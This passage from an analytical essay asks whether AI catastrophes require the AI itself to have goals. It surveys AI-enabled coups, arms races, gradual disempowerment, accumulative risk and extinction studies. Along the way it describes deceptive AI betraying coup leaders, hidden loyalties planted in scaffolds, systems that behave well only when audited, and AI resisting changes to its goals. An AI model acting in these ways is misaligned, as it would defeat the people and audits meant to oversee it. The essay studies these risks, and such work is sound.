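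The balance between the two kinds of step depends on the route to power. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses three routes. In a military coup, the plotters subvert existing armed forces. Alternatively, a private group builds its own AI-controlled forces. In autocratisation, an elected leader uses AI to dismantle the checks on their power. Autocratisation relies most on advice and could begin while people still hold every office, so a goal-free predictor would probably contribute most there. The other two routes depend much more on machines that can fight.

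Davidson and colleagues have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as strategy and weapons development. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of an AI that used computation as efficiently as the human brain. They identify three features of such systems that would make coups easier, and a goal-free predictor changes each of them:

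- Singular loyalty, in which AI workers obey one leader. A predictor has no loyalty to anyone, but a scaffold built on it pursues whatever goal its operator types in, so control of the code has the same effect.
- Secret loyalty, in which an AI appears to serve the public while working for a hidden master. Scientist AI's training aims to prevent hidden goals of this kind. An insider could still hide the goal in the scaffold, or tamper with the prior or the data, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a separate problem.
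- Exclusive access, in which a few people keep the most capable AI for themselves. Removing the AI's goals does nothing about this.

Staging a coup with AI makes it easier for a misaligned AI to take power, because whoever stages the coup has to trust the AI and get rid of the people who could have kept it in check. Davidson and colleagues mention the possibility that a deceptive AI helps with a coup and later seizes power from the person who led it. A predictor without hidden goals would make that betrayal less likely. But they also expect people to be less willing to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned, so making AI more trustworthy removes one reason not to attempt a coup.

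Many countries have had a coup and later recovered their institutions, so a coup in one country is not usually a catastrophe in the sense used here. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI could make the result permanent. Strikes and disobedience lose much of their force when machines can do the strikers' jobs, and the new rulers could replace their own allies before any of them turned against the regime. If the country also led the world in AI, its rulers might come to dominate other countries.

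Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems refuse to help with coups. With a goal-free predictor, this rule would have to go into the guardrail. The design in the 2026 paper allows this because designers choose which harmful event the guardrail checks for. One of the paper's examples is a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor. But Davidson and colleagues list the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to attempt a coup, and those leaders may be able to change the guardrail or run a copy of the predictor without it.

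Safeguards that no single person can remove are more promising. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, that no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that companies share their best systems with several independent groups. Sharing would put dangerous knowledge within reach of more people, but it would also help defenders. For example, a parliamentary committee with the same predictor could ask how likely it is that the defence minister is planning a coup, and the predictor has no goal of protecting the minister.

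### Whether users' own aims limit the harm

Most people who use a predictor do not want a catastrophe, whereas every copy of a misaligned AI might pursue the same harmful goal. A hundred million users have many goals, which often conflict, and most users would stop a plan once they saw it hurting people. If catastrophe required a user who wanted one, the risk would come from a very small group.

That group exists, and as with weapons, only one of its members has to succeed. A loop would add to the danger by doing work that would otherwise need accomplices, any of whom might go to the police. It would still have to get materials and avoid detection, so intent and a good plan may not be enough.

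Careless users are far more numerous. If a hundred million people run loops and one in a million states a goal whose highest-ranked plan is seriously harmful, 100 such loops will be running at any time. Few of them would control enough money or machinery to kill millions of people. The more worrying users are those with such resources, like an army that tells its system to keep a weapons network running and forgets to say that officers must be able to turn it off.

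Davidson and colleagues think that the most plausible coups involve someone who at first seeks much less power than a coup would give them. A president might begin by asking an AI system how to get a budget through a hostile parliament, then how to delay an election during an emergency. At each point the president could sincerely deny wanting a dictatorship, so a check on users' intentions might reveal nothing wrong until quite late.

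Rival governments can also produce an outcome that neither wants. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning of people who want their country to race for AGI, meaning AI agents that match the most competent humans in every cognitive skill. If neither of two countries races, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A country therefore gets a higher payoff by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). If each government asks an honest predictor which choice would give it the higher payoff, the correct answer is to race. If both then race, each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would have got if both had held back.

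The loss can be much larger than one point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing leaves less time for caution and increases several risks of catastrophes that kill at least 100 million people. One of these is preventive war. If leaders believe that AGI would let a rival dominate them, their desire for security gives them a reason to attack before the rival gets it, especially if the rival can't credibly promise not to use it that way. A predictor with no goals of its own could strengthen that reason by correctly predicting that the rival is likely to succeed within two years.

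But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the payoffs that make racing look sensible. They doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, and they argue that the added dangers threaten the winner too. If those dangers reduced the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2, each country would do better to hold back as long as the other did. Both governments could then learn from an accurate predictor that winning is worth less than they thought, which could help prevent the race. Each would still have to believe that the other had accepted the same estimate, and governments that distrust each other may well doubt each other's predictors.

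## Gradual loss of human influence through goal-free tools

People might also lose control of their societies without anyone aiming at it, unlike the harms in the previous section, which began with a user's cruel or careless aim. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. A factory owner has to pay wages to get workers, and a government can't completely ignore the people it needs as taxpayers and soldiers. AI that does the same work removes that need, and economies, cultures and states can then drift away from what people want through a series of individually reasonable decisions.

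The argument assumes that AI can replace people almost everywhere, but not that any AI system seeks power. Such AI is easiest to imagine as agents that plan and act. To see what the argument implies for the necessity claim, we can rebuild it using only predictors, classifiers, text and image generators, and fixed scripts.

### Economy, culture and state

People influence these systems explicitly, through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues think AI can weaken both kinds of influence.

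People earn wages because employers need their work, and companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, people lose both the income and their part in business decisions.

So far, people have produced almost everything that other people read, watch and believe. A belief that made its followers stop working or stop having children tended to disappear along with them. This limit on ruinous beliefs weakens once machines do the work, because a community can then hold them and stay rich. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which rejects much of the wider argument, calls this a great point.

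The state depends on people for taxes, administration and force. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the end point that Kulveit and colleagues envision as an effective bureaucracy run by AI, with no working means of democratic participation.

The three domains can also make one another worse. Companies that earn most of their money from AI can pay for political campaigns, a culture that admires automation makes voters more tolerant of it, and a government that lives on AI revenue has reason to protect the industry. Suppose people's influence in each domain drops by 10 points, and every point lost in one domain costs another 0.2 points in each of the other two. The total drop *L* in each domain is then

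*L* = 10 + 0.4*L*, or about 17 points.

If each point lost in one area lowers each of the others by 0.4 points, the total drop is 50 points. At 0.5 or more, the decline continues until no influence is left. The argument depends heavily on how strong these links are. The links can also work in people's favour, since voters who still have influence over the state can use it to repair the economy.

### A state that no longer lives on wages

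A state's tax base is the total income or wealth it can tax. Suppose a country earns 1,000 billion a year, of which 600 billion is wages and 400 billion is capital income (profits, rent and interest). The government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. Automation then cuts the wage share from 60% to 20%, while total output either stays the same or doubles.

| Billions a year | Before | Same output | Doubled output |
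|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| Capital income | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 60 | 120 |
| Tax from capital income | 60 | 120 | 240 |
| Total tax | 240 | 180 | 360 |
| Share of tax from wages | 75% | 33% | 33% |

If output stays the same, the government loses a quarter of its revenue. If output doubles, its revenue rises by 50%, while workers' income after tax falls from 420 billion to 280 billion. The extra 120 billion in tax would cover most of that loss without raising tax rates. The worry is therefore that a government would have less reason to support people who had lost their wages, even though it could easily afford to.

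The owners of capital would also have more bargaining power. If the government in the richer case raised its tax on capital income from 15% to 20%, and more than a quarter of that income moved abroad, it would collect less than before. Each country then has a reason to keep the rate low, whatever its voters prefer.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares this future to states that depend on oil revenue. It argues that such states lose their incentive to look after their people, and that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is a poor description of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil money on public jobs and subsidies. The two monarchies fit a narrower version of the argument, in which a state that doesn't need its citizens' taxes can be generous to them and still give them little say. Norway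 is a counterexample to both versions. It was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves and has remained one, which suggests that institutions may survive oil wealth if they exist before it arrives.

### How far goal-free tools go

A system that only makes predictions can give advice that officials always follow. Suppose the system is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and an official is right on 80%, with independent errors. They disagree on 23% of questions, and the official is right in about one in six of those disagreements. An official who can't tell when that is the case will be right most often by never overruling the system.

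The office can lose its skill through staff turnover alone, even if nobody forgets anything. If 5% of the staff leave each year and their replacements have always followed the predictor, after 20 years only about 36% of the staff will ever have decided a case themselves. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that each time an institution bypasses people, it becomes less able to use human judgment, until people lack the expertise and standing to contest a decision.

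However, someone still chooses the questions. A minister who asks which policy will most increase growth gets a different answer from one who asks which will most reduce poverty. Such advice therefore mostly moves influence from ordinary officials to whoever chooses the questions. People lose that influence altogether only if the minister has no real choice of question either.

*Automated credit and benefits.* A credit-scoring classifier and a fixed script are also enough to reduce human influence. The script refuses every loan with more than a 10% chance of missed payments. It never compares the effects of lending and refusing, so it has at most the weak tilt of the reweighted tumour classifier. Before automation, an applicant might have persuaded one of 200 loan officers to make an exception. Now every decision depends on the 10% cutoff, which is set in a single file, and the clerk who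 answers the phone can't make an exception.

That number is also easier to correct than the habits of 200 officers, if someone with authority wants to. Officials can delay the correction for a long time, as they did with Australia's Robodebt scheme, which also applied a simple fixed rule, but a court eventually ruled against the scheme.

*Generated culture.* A generator with no preferences can fill a culture with its products because the audience selects which ones spread. Suppose it writes thousands of songs at random, and listeners share one of them 5% more each week. After a year, they share it about 13 times as much as at the start, whether or not the song is good for them. A platform that always plays the song with the highest predicted listening time speeds this up, though by the earlier test the platform's code and the predictor together are goal-directed.

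It is less clear that generated culture would harm people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people with money will still decide what sells, and that others will copy those who visibly flourish. But culture also shapes what people want, which weakens this argument. Someone who grew up with songs that praise leaving every decision to a machine may want more songs like that.

Goal-free tools can replace some paid work. Translators, claims assessors and doctors who read scans are mostly paid for answers, which these tools can provide. But builders, nurses and managers of large projects have to take many actions in sequence and adjust each one to the result of the last. A predictor can advise these people without replacing them.

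An AI tool that needs human users could still replace many of their colleagues. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. Suppose a tool lets each of 100 claims assessors handle five times as many claims. If the number of claims stays the same, 20 assessors keep their jobs. If cheaper service triples the number of claims, 60 do. The employer still needs the assessors who remain, and in the first case a strike by 20 people would stop all the work that 100 used to do.

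Falling prices would push employers to automate whatever they can. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing cost of a fixed AI task is falling at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They argue that cheap automated cognitive work would spread even if the best models stopped improving. The remaining human tasks would then be the slowest and most expensive part of the business, giving employers more reason to automate those too.

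I think goal-free tools could substantially lower the share of income that goes to wages, though probably not to nearly zero. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument is most convincing when the economy no longer needs people at all.

### Whether competition can take the place of agents

A misaligned AI's goals would explain why control keeps moving away from people, but if AI systems have no goals of their own, something else must explain it. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* points out that states and corporations also behave like goal-oriented entities. As an illustration, it assigns 60% of the world's agency to individual people and 20% each to corporations and states. On this view, giving every person a loyal AI assistant would help only somewhat, because people would still share the world with powerful organisations.

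Competition can favour automation even if most managers dislike it. Suppose half of an industry's business belongs to firms that keep people in charge and grow by 3% a year, and the other half belongs to firms that let a predictor decide and grow by 10%. After 30 years the second group has about 88% of the business. No manager has to change their mind for this to happen, because the automated firms outgrow the others. States that fear one another may face a similar choice about whether to automate their armed forces.

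Competition between firms can replace an AI's own motive in the argument that humans could gradually lose influence, but it doesn't give a predictor new abilities. A firm that wants a factory without workers needs machines that respond to broken parts and late deliveries. It could build them by running a predictor in a loop that pursues the firm's goal, but the combined system would then have a goal.

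Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect a security force strengthened by AI to hold off a revolution. But as with a coup, a classifier can only identify opponents, so a ruler without machines that can fight still needs police and soldiers.

Competitive pressure also has limits. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that only a few states and companies lead in AI, so their leaders could agree to hold back before they lost control themselves. They deal with one another repeatedly, and any of them can punish a partner who cheats. But they would have to agree on how to share the gains, and there may be no division that all of them consider fair. Some leaders might also accept a deal that makes them rich for life but takes influence away from later generations.

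### Many small harms and a final shock

AI might also lead to disaster even if people keep their jobs and their say in decisions. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

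Efficiency improvements at different organisations can be harmless separately but harmful together. For example, a hospital has enough generator fuel for five days, and engineers can repair a major power grid failure in three. The power company then replaces its experienced engineers with an automated fault finder, so major repairs take four days. The hospital starts using demand forecasts to keep less fuel in stock, enough for three and a half days. The hospital would have power throughout a major failure after either change alone, but after both it would lose power for half a day.

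Kasirzadeh develops the idea in a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people don't believe official announcements, and governments busy with their own crises can't cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

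Goal-free tools could produce most of the background conditions. Classifiers are enough for mass surveillance, generators can produce fake news, and predictors can replace many office jobs. The story does rely on two kinds of agents: assistants that adapt their manipulation to each person's reactions, and networks of hijacked devices that act for themselves. Neither seems essential, since people can run disinformation campaigns and a severe solar storm could also cause the final shock by blacking out power grids.

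The claim that society would never recover is harder to accept. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more connected. Her example is COVID-19, which quickly spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread fast, but most institutions survived it, so it is also some evidence of resilience. She acknowledges that researchers still need to model these feedbacks and check the models against historical data.

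Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment as separate dangers that rest on different assumptions. Someone who thinks people will always have paid work can reject gradual disempowerment and still worry about accumulative risk.

### Telling dependence from lost influence

People already depend on machines they don't understand, and this alone isn't a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way of ever regaining it, so a temporary loss of control doesn't qualify. Suppose there is a 50% chance that institutions hand most important decisions to AI this century. If they do, suppose there is a 20% chance that people find they can't change those arrangements, and if they can't, a 10% chance that they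 never regain the ability. The chance of permanent disempowerment is then 1%, far below the 50% chance of heavy dependence. Most disagreement about the argument is probably over the 20% and 10% figures.

People can follow a machine's advice without losing influence, just as a patient who follows a good doctor's advice still gets what they want. *Who's in Charge?* treats deference as a problem only in some cases, for example when it gives people a distorted picture of reality or leads them to value judgments that aren't really theirs.

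Loss of skill is easy to miss because it appears only when the tool is absent. Suppose a doctor finds 80% of tumours alone and 90% with a classifier, but after two years with the classifier finds only 70% alone. A study that compares doctors with and without the tool in the first month would show a clear benefit. To find the loss, researchers would have to test the same doctors unaided before and after the two years. Patients may still be better off overall. If the classifier is unavailable on one day in a hundred, the doctor finds 89.8% of tumours. The greater danger is a lasting fault in the classifier, because fewer doctors would be skilled enough to notice it.

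Employment figures have a different problem, which is that many things besides AI affect hiring. Suppose the number of young workers falls by 12% in the jobs most exposed to AI and by 8% in the least exposed. AI would seem to explain only the four-point difference, and perhaps not all of that. Higher interest rates might have hurt software companies more than restaurants, or those companies might have hired too many people a few years earlier. Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firms would remove some of these other explanations, because both kinds of job depend on the same firm's finances.

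Surveys of how many firms use AI are, by themselves, weak evidence of how much influence people have lost, because a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot and a firm that lets a model choose which employees to dismiss both count as users. Researchers would learn more by asking how often staff overrule the system and whether the firm could work for a month without it.

### Votes, property and earlier automation

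*How to Count AIs* (2026) considers whether its legal proposal for AI agents would speed up disempowerment, and replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* also expects people to keep their votes, but thinks that real power will have moved elsewhere. This has happened to the British monarch, who still formally approves every law but has almost no say in what the laws contain. The comparison doesn't fit a quiet loss of influence very well, though, because the transfer of power took a civil war, the execution of one king and the overthrow of another, which suggests that people with formal power may fight to keep real power when they see themselves losing it.

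A stronger objection is that people would still own the capital, and this objection is even stronger when the AI has no goals. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the people who own capital, and if they do, governments can tax those wages at more than 50%. A predictor that wants nothing has no use for money, so it seems unlikely to end up with any. Instead, a few owners would probably become extremely powerful. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a rough guess that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment is ten times more likely than everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI.

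That is little comfort to people who own almost nothing. Ownership also protects people less securely when it is their only protection. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on investments depends on the state to enforce her claim to them. I therefore think the goal-free version of the argument mainly supports a prediction about most people, not everyone. It overlaps with the deliberate seizure of power discussed earlier, but here nobody has to plan it.

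Gradual change should also give people time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work until the problem is clearer and AI can help with it. An honest predictor would be particularly useful, because voters could ask how likely a policy is to leave them unable to reverse it. But Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. Emissions rose despite decades of good forecasts, so good forecasts may not be enough here either.

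Earlier automation gives some reason for optimism. People moved from farms to factories and then to offices, and employers needed them at each stage. Jedlička criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for describing feedback that makes matters worse but omitting feedback that would slow the decline, such as organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. These revolts had little lasting direct effect, but Jedlička thinks workers displaced today may be better able to organise because many are highly skilled. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike for rules on AI. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps better able to absorb job losses than the United States, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

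Resistance isn't always reassuring. Jedlička warns that the expectation of very advanced AI could provoke serious social conflict before such AI exists. The comparison with earlier automation works only while displaced workers have other jobs to move to. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a world without such jobs, which is less likely if the machines can only answer questions.

Even if the institutions are at fault, AI contributes to the harm if they would have gone on serving people without it, much as the fault finder and the fuel forecasts contributed to the hospital's blackout. A sceptic might say that this describes bad institutions rather than dangerous AI, since the predictor has done nothing wrong and the remedy for a government that stops listening to its citizens is presumably a better constitution. Grey and Segerie (2025) accept much of this description in *The AI Risk Spectrum*.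 They class mass unemployment and loss of human ability as "systemic" risks, which can arise even if no single AI system behaves badly.

The sceptic has a better case about what to do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by any single agent. In its main example, people lose their jobs and can no longer afford what they need to survive. It concludes that much of the risk would have to be managed after the AI is built, by controlling how society adopts it and meeting people's basic needs. Removing a model's goals would make it less likely to replace every worker, but would not change who owns it or whom the government has to listen to.

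## How severe and how reversible these catastrophes would be

Defenders of the necessity claim can accept that goal-free systems sometimes do serious damage, but take the weaker position that people can find the fault and stop the system before the damage becomes a catastrophe. They can argue that a system with no preferred outcome has no reason to hide its faults, resist shutdown or work around a repair.

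### Why a goal-free system would not resist

This argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. One such aim is avoiding interference, as in the election plan that involved hiding from the campaign's lawyers. Another is keeping the final goal unchanged. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the example of an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. If someone changed its goal to minimising paperclips, there would be fewer of them, so the AI has a reason to prevent the change. A predictor with no goals of its own has no reason to pursue either aim.

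Tarsney concludes that the idea that agents seek power by default has some truth but may not predict much. Without knowing an agent's final goals, we often can't say which of its options gives it more power. The idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, so removing goals probably matters most in very capable systems.

An AI system also needs skill to resist human control. Current systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as reported in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. A system without goals might acquire some of these abilities, but it would have no disposition to use them against its operators.

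Testing is much more useful when a system doesn't hide its faults from auditors. Suppose each audit has an independent 20% chance of finding a certain fault. Ten audits have an 89% chance of finding it, and 20 have a 99% chance. But if the system can recognise audits and behaves well during them, a thousand audits may find nothing.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong outcome

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue formally that the danger comes from competence. In their model, a designer has preferences about outcomes but can give an agent only an approximation of them. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy that scores best on the approximation.

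They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first, V₀, is the best result the designer can expect from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and leaves the world much as it was. The second, V̄, is the best result to expect from an agent that knows the environment but pursues an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot of this kind might rearrange the world beyond recognition. The threshold for catastrophe, V†, lies between the two:

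V̄ + σ̄/2 ≤ V† ≤ V₀

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the designer's reward in the second case. If rewards run from −1 to 1, with V₀ = 0.5, V̄ = 0.01 and σ̄ = 0.02, the threshold can be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.5.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent falls below the threshold unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. A person who chooses between two outcomes a million times conveys at most a million bits. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

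Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe. For example, a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid is unlikely to do much damage if it acts at random, because it would need considerable skill even to write a change that the engineers accept.

The proof gives only limited support to the necessity claim because it describes one route to catastrophe without ruling out others. A trusted predictor is also very different from an agent that acts at random. Its estimates draw on a lot of information about the grid, and engineers accept them because they are usually right. If the predictor overestimates how much current a line can carry, the mistake may pass a review that would have stopped a random change.

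### Four ways that correction can fail

Even if the AI never resists, stopping a harm takes time. If a fault does damage at a steady rate, then roughly

total harm = rate × (time to notice + time to agree to act + time to withdraw the system) + harm already under way

A hostile AI could lengthen any of these delays. Removing its goals prevents that, but the delays have other causes too.

The damage may spread faster than anyone can react. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Windows software at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, or about 109,000 for each of the 78 minutes it was available. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reported that this was less than 1% of all Windows devices. Even so,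 the insurance services firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies lost over $5 billion, and Delta Air Lines cancelled thousands of flights, according to CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a template for detecting attacks defined 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. The mismatch had been on customers' computers since February, but every earlier test and update accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. The July update required a particular value. When the software looked for the missing input, it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. The fault was not in CrowdStrike's AI models and had no goal behind it. Like the flood predictor whose dam never opened in training, the software was never tested under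 the condition that made it fail.

Even after the update was withdrawn, someone had to restart each crashed computer in safe mode to remove the defective file, TechTarget reported. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), over 97% of its Windows sensors (the programs installed on individual computers) were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. Those percentages include computers that never received the update, so the crashed ones probably recovered more slowly. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases. If it had first sent the update to only 1% of the computers that crashed, and noticed the problem just as quickly, about 85,000 would have crashed.

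Correcting a system doesn't undo the harm it has already caused, and this problem would be far worse in a war. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* includes unintended escalation caused by automated systems that miscalculate or undermine nuclear deterrence. Operators can switch off a warning system in seconds, but that won't bring back missiles that leaders launched because of it. Similarly, shutting down a predictor won't stop a virus that an attacker has already released.

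People may also notice the harm too late. The CrowdStrike crashes were obvious at once, but the errors behind the cod quotas and Robodebt lasted for years. Some harms would be hard to find even if people looked for them. Suppose a billion people follow a predictor's dietary advice, and it raises their yearly risk of death from 1% to 1.02%. An extra 200,000 people would die each year, but a one-year trial would need almost four million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

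An institution may defend a system even after people notice its faults. The British Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu whose faults made money appear to be missing from local branches. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office wrongfully prosecuted about 1,000 of the subpostmasters who ran those branches, according to STV News' *Post Office Inquiry*. Some went to prison. At least 13 suicides have been linked to the scandal, and at least 59 more people contemplated suicide, according to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*.

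Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry found that some employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors, but the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). Horizon itself did nothing to prevent its correction. An institution is probably a much weaker opponent than a superintelligent agent, because its staff can talk to journalists and courts can overrule it. But the prosecutions went on for 16 years, and a government that relied on a faulty system to stay in power might defend it for longer.

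Finally, people may be unable to withdraw the system because they have no alternative. A Post Office procurement notice extends the Horizon contract to 31 March 2027 to keep the service running, and says another six to 12 months may be needed. The BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year* describes the replacement as "still a long way off". The notice concerns a version called HNG-X, while the inquiry's finding was about "Legacy Horizon", so the extension shows how long it takes to replace a system, but not that the old faults remain.

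With a more important system, this delay alone could be catastrophic. Suppose a predictor plans the world's medicine deliveries and has a fault that kills 20,000 people a month. The operators could switch it off at any time, but if nobody can run the old delivery network any more, doing so might kill 50,000 a month. They would be right to keep using it, and if a replacement took five years, the fault would kill 1.2 million people in the meantime.

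Correcting one fault also doesn't end the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI catastrophes could occur at several stages, including long after AGI arrives. If 20 potentially catastrophic faults arise over a century, and people have an independent 95% chance of correcting each in time, the chance that they correct all 20 is only 36%.

The lack of resistance is still an advantage. People can prepare for all four problems by releasing systems in stages, monitoring their effects, protecting staff who report faults and keeping a working alternative. A capable agent with its own goals might look for a way around each of these precautions.

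### Whether extinction requires a goal

RAND, an American research organisation, examined the extreme case in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then looked for counterexamples involving nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, summarised the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

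The team concluded that even detonating all of the roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. Pathogens were a plausible extinction threat, but to kill everyone they would have to reach communities that isolated themselves. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Reducing eight billion people to 5,000 would take a death rate of 99.99994%. Ordinary climate change would also fall short of extinction, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

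RAND found that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- an objective to cause it
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it have gone

Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident", which supports the necessity claim. But the report's conclusion, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), calls extinction implausible in the three scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", and that actor could be a person using a goal-free predictor. The person would still need a way to reach the last survivors, which would probably require machines that act without supervision.

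The opposing view is that a pandemic or nuclear war can begin without the AI having any such objective. A false warning could start a war, and a predictor's mistake about an unfamiliar experiment could lead a laboratory to release a pathogen by accident. Either could kill many millions of people, which would be a catastrophe even if RAND is right that humanity would survive. RAND's study excluded societal collapse, so it is weak evidence about catastrophes short of extinction.

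Extinction could also follow later without anyone intending it. The RAND report acknowledges that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, and that the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived to rebuild. If the survivors needed 200 years to recover, and each year faced a 1% chance of a second disaster that would kill them all, they would have only a 13% chance of lasting that long. The 1% is invented, but the example shows that the first disaster could lead to extinction without killing everyone itself. This seems to conflict with Vermeer's claim about accidents.

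The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that an AI could take control without killing most people. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants. An AI, or a group of people using one, could take power in a similar way and cause extinction later. Fewer people would then need to die at the start, but someone would still have to want extinction afterwards, so the argument does little to show that a system without goals could cause it by accident.

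The Existential Risk Observatory makes a more relevant objection, that RAND had no good reason to assume a future AI would be limited to three methods. A goal-free predictor might help people discover one of Bostrom's black-ball technologies, and we can't tell from RAND's three scenarios whether any exist.

### How the routes compare

The ratings below are rough judgments, and the last row describes a misaligned agent for comparison. The evidence is best for harms much smaller than a catastrophe, and the estimates for the worst outcomes rely mainly on argument.

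| Route | Plausible severity | Speed | Chance of correction | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that many people act on | Millions of deaths | Months to decades | Good if the harm is visible, poor if it appears late | Good for smaller disasters, none at this scale |
| False warning or self-fulfilling forecast of war | Many millions of deaths, with extinction unlikely | Minutes to days | Fair before a launch, almost none afterwards | Well-documented false alarms, but no resulting war |
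| Biological attack with a predictor's help | Millions of deaths or more, possibly extinction | Weeks to years | Poor after release, though vaccines and isolation would help | Some trials with novices, little on experts |
| Accident with a new technology | Unknown, up to extinction | Seconds to years | Very poor if the first trial is fatal | Mostly thought experiments |
| Seizure of power by a user | Lasting collapse of institutions | Days to years | Fair early on, poor once machines replace soldiers and workers | Many past coups, but little evidence on AI's contribution |
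| Gradual loss of influence | Lasting loss of most people's say in society | Decades | Good early on, worse as dependence grows | Economic arguments and partial historical comparisons |
| Misaligned agent | Up to extinction | Unknown | Poor if the agent is capable enough to resist | Formal arguments, but no catastrophe so far |

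## Whether the claim is trivial once human and institutional goals count

All the routes in that comparison where the AI has no goals involve people who do. The attacker wants people to die, the ruler wants more power, and even the doctors who follow a predictor's bad advice want to cure their patients. A defender of the necessity claim might therefore reply that these catastrophes needed human goals, even if the AI had none.

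### The AI's goals or anyone's goals

That reply changes the claim. On the narrow reading, an AI catastrophe cannot happen unless the AI system itself has goals. On the wide reading, it cannot happen unless someone involved has goals, whether the AI, its user, its developer or anyone else.

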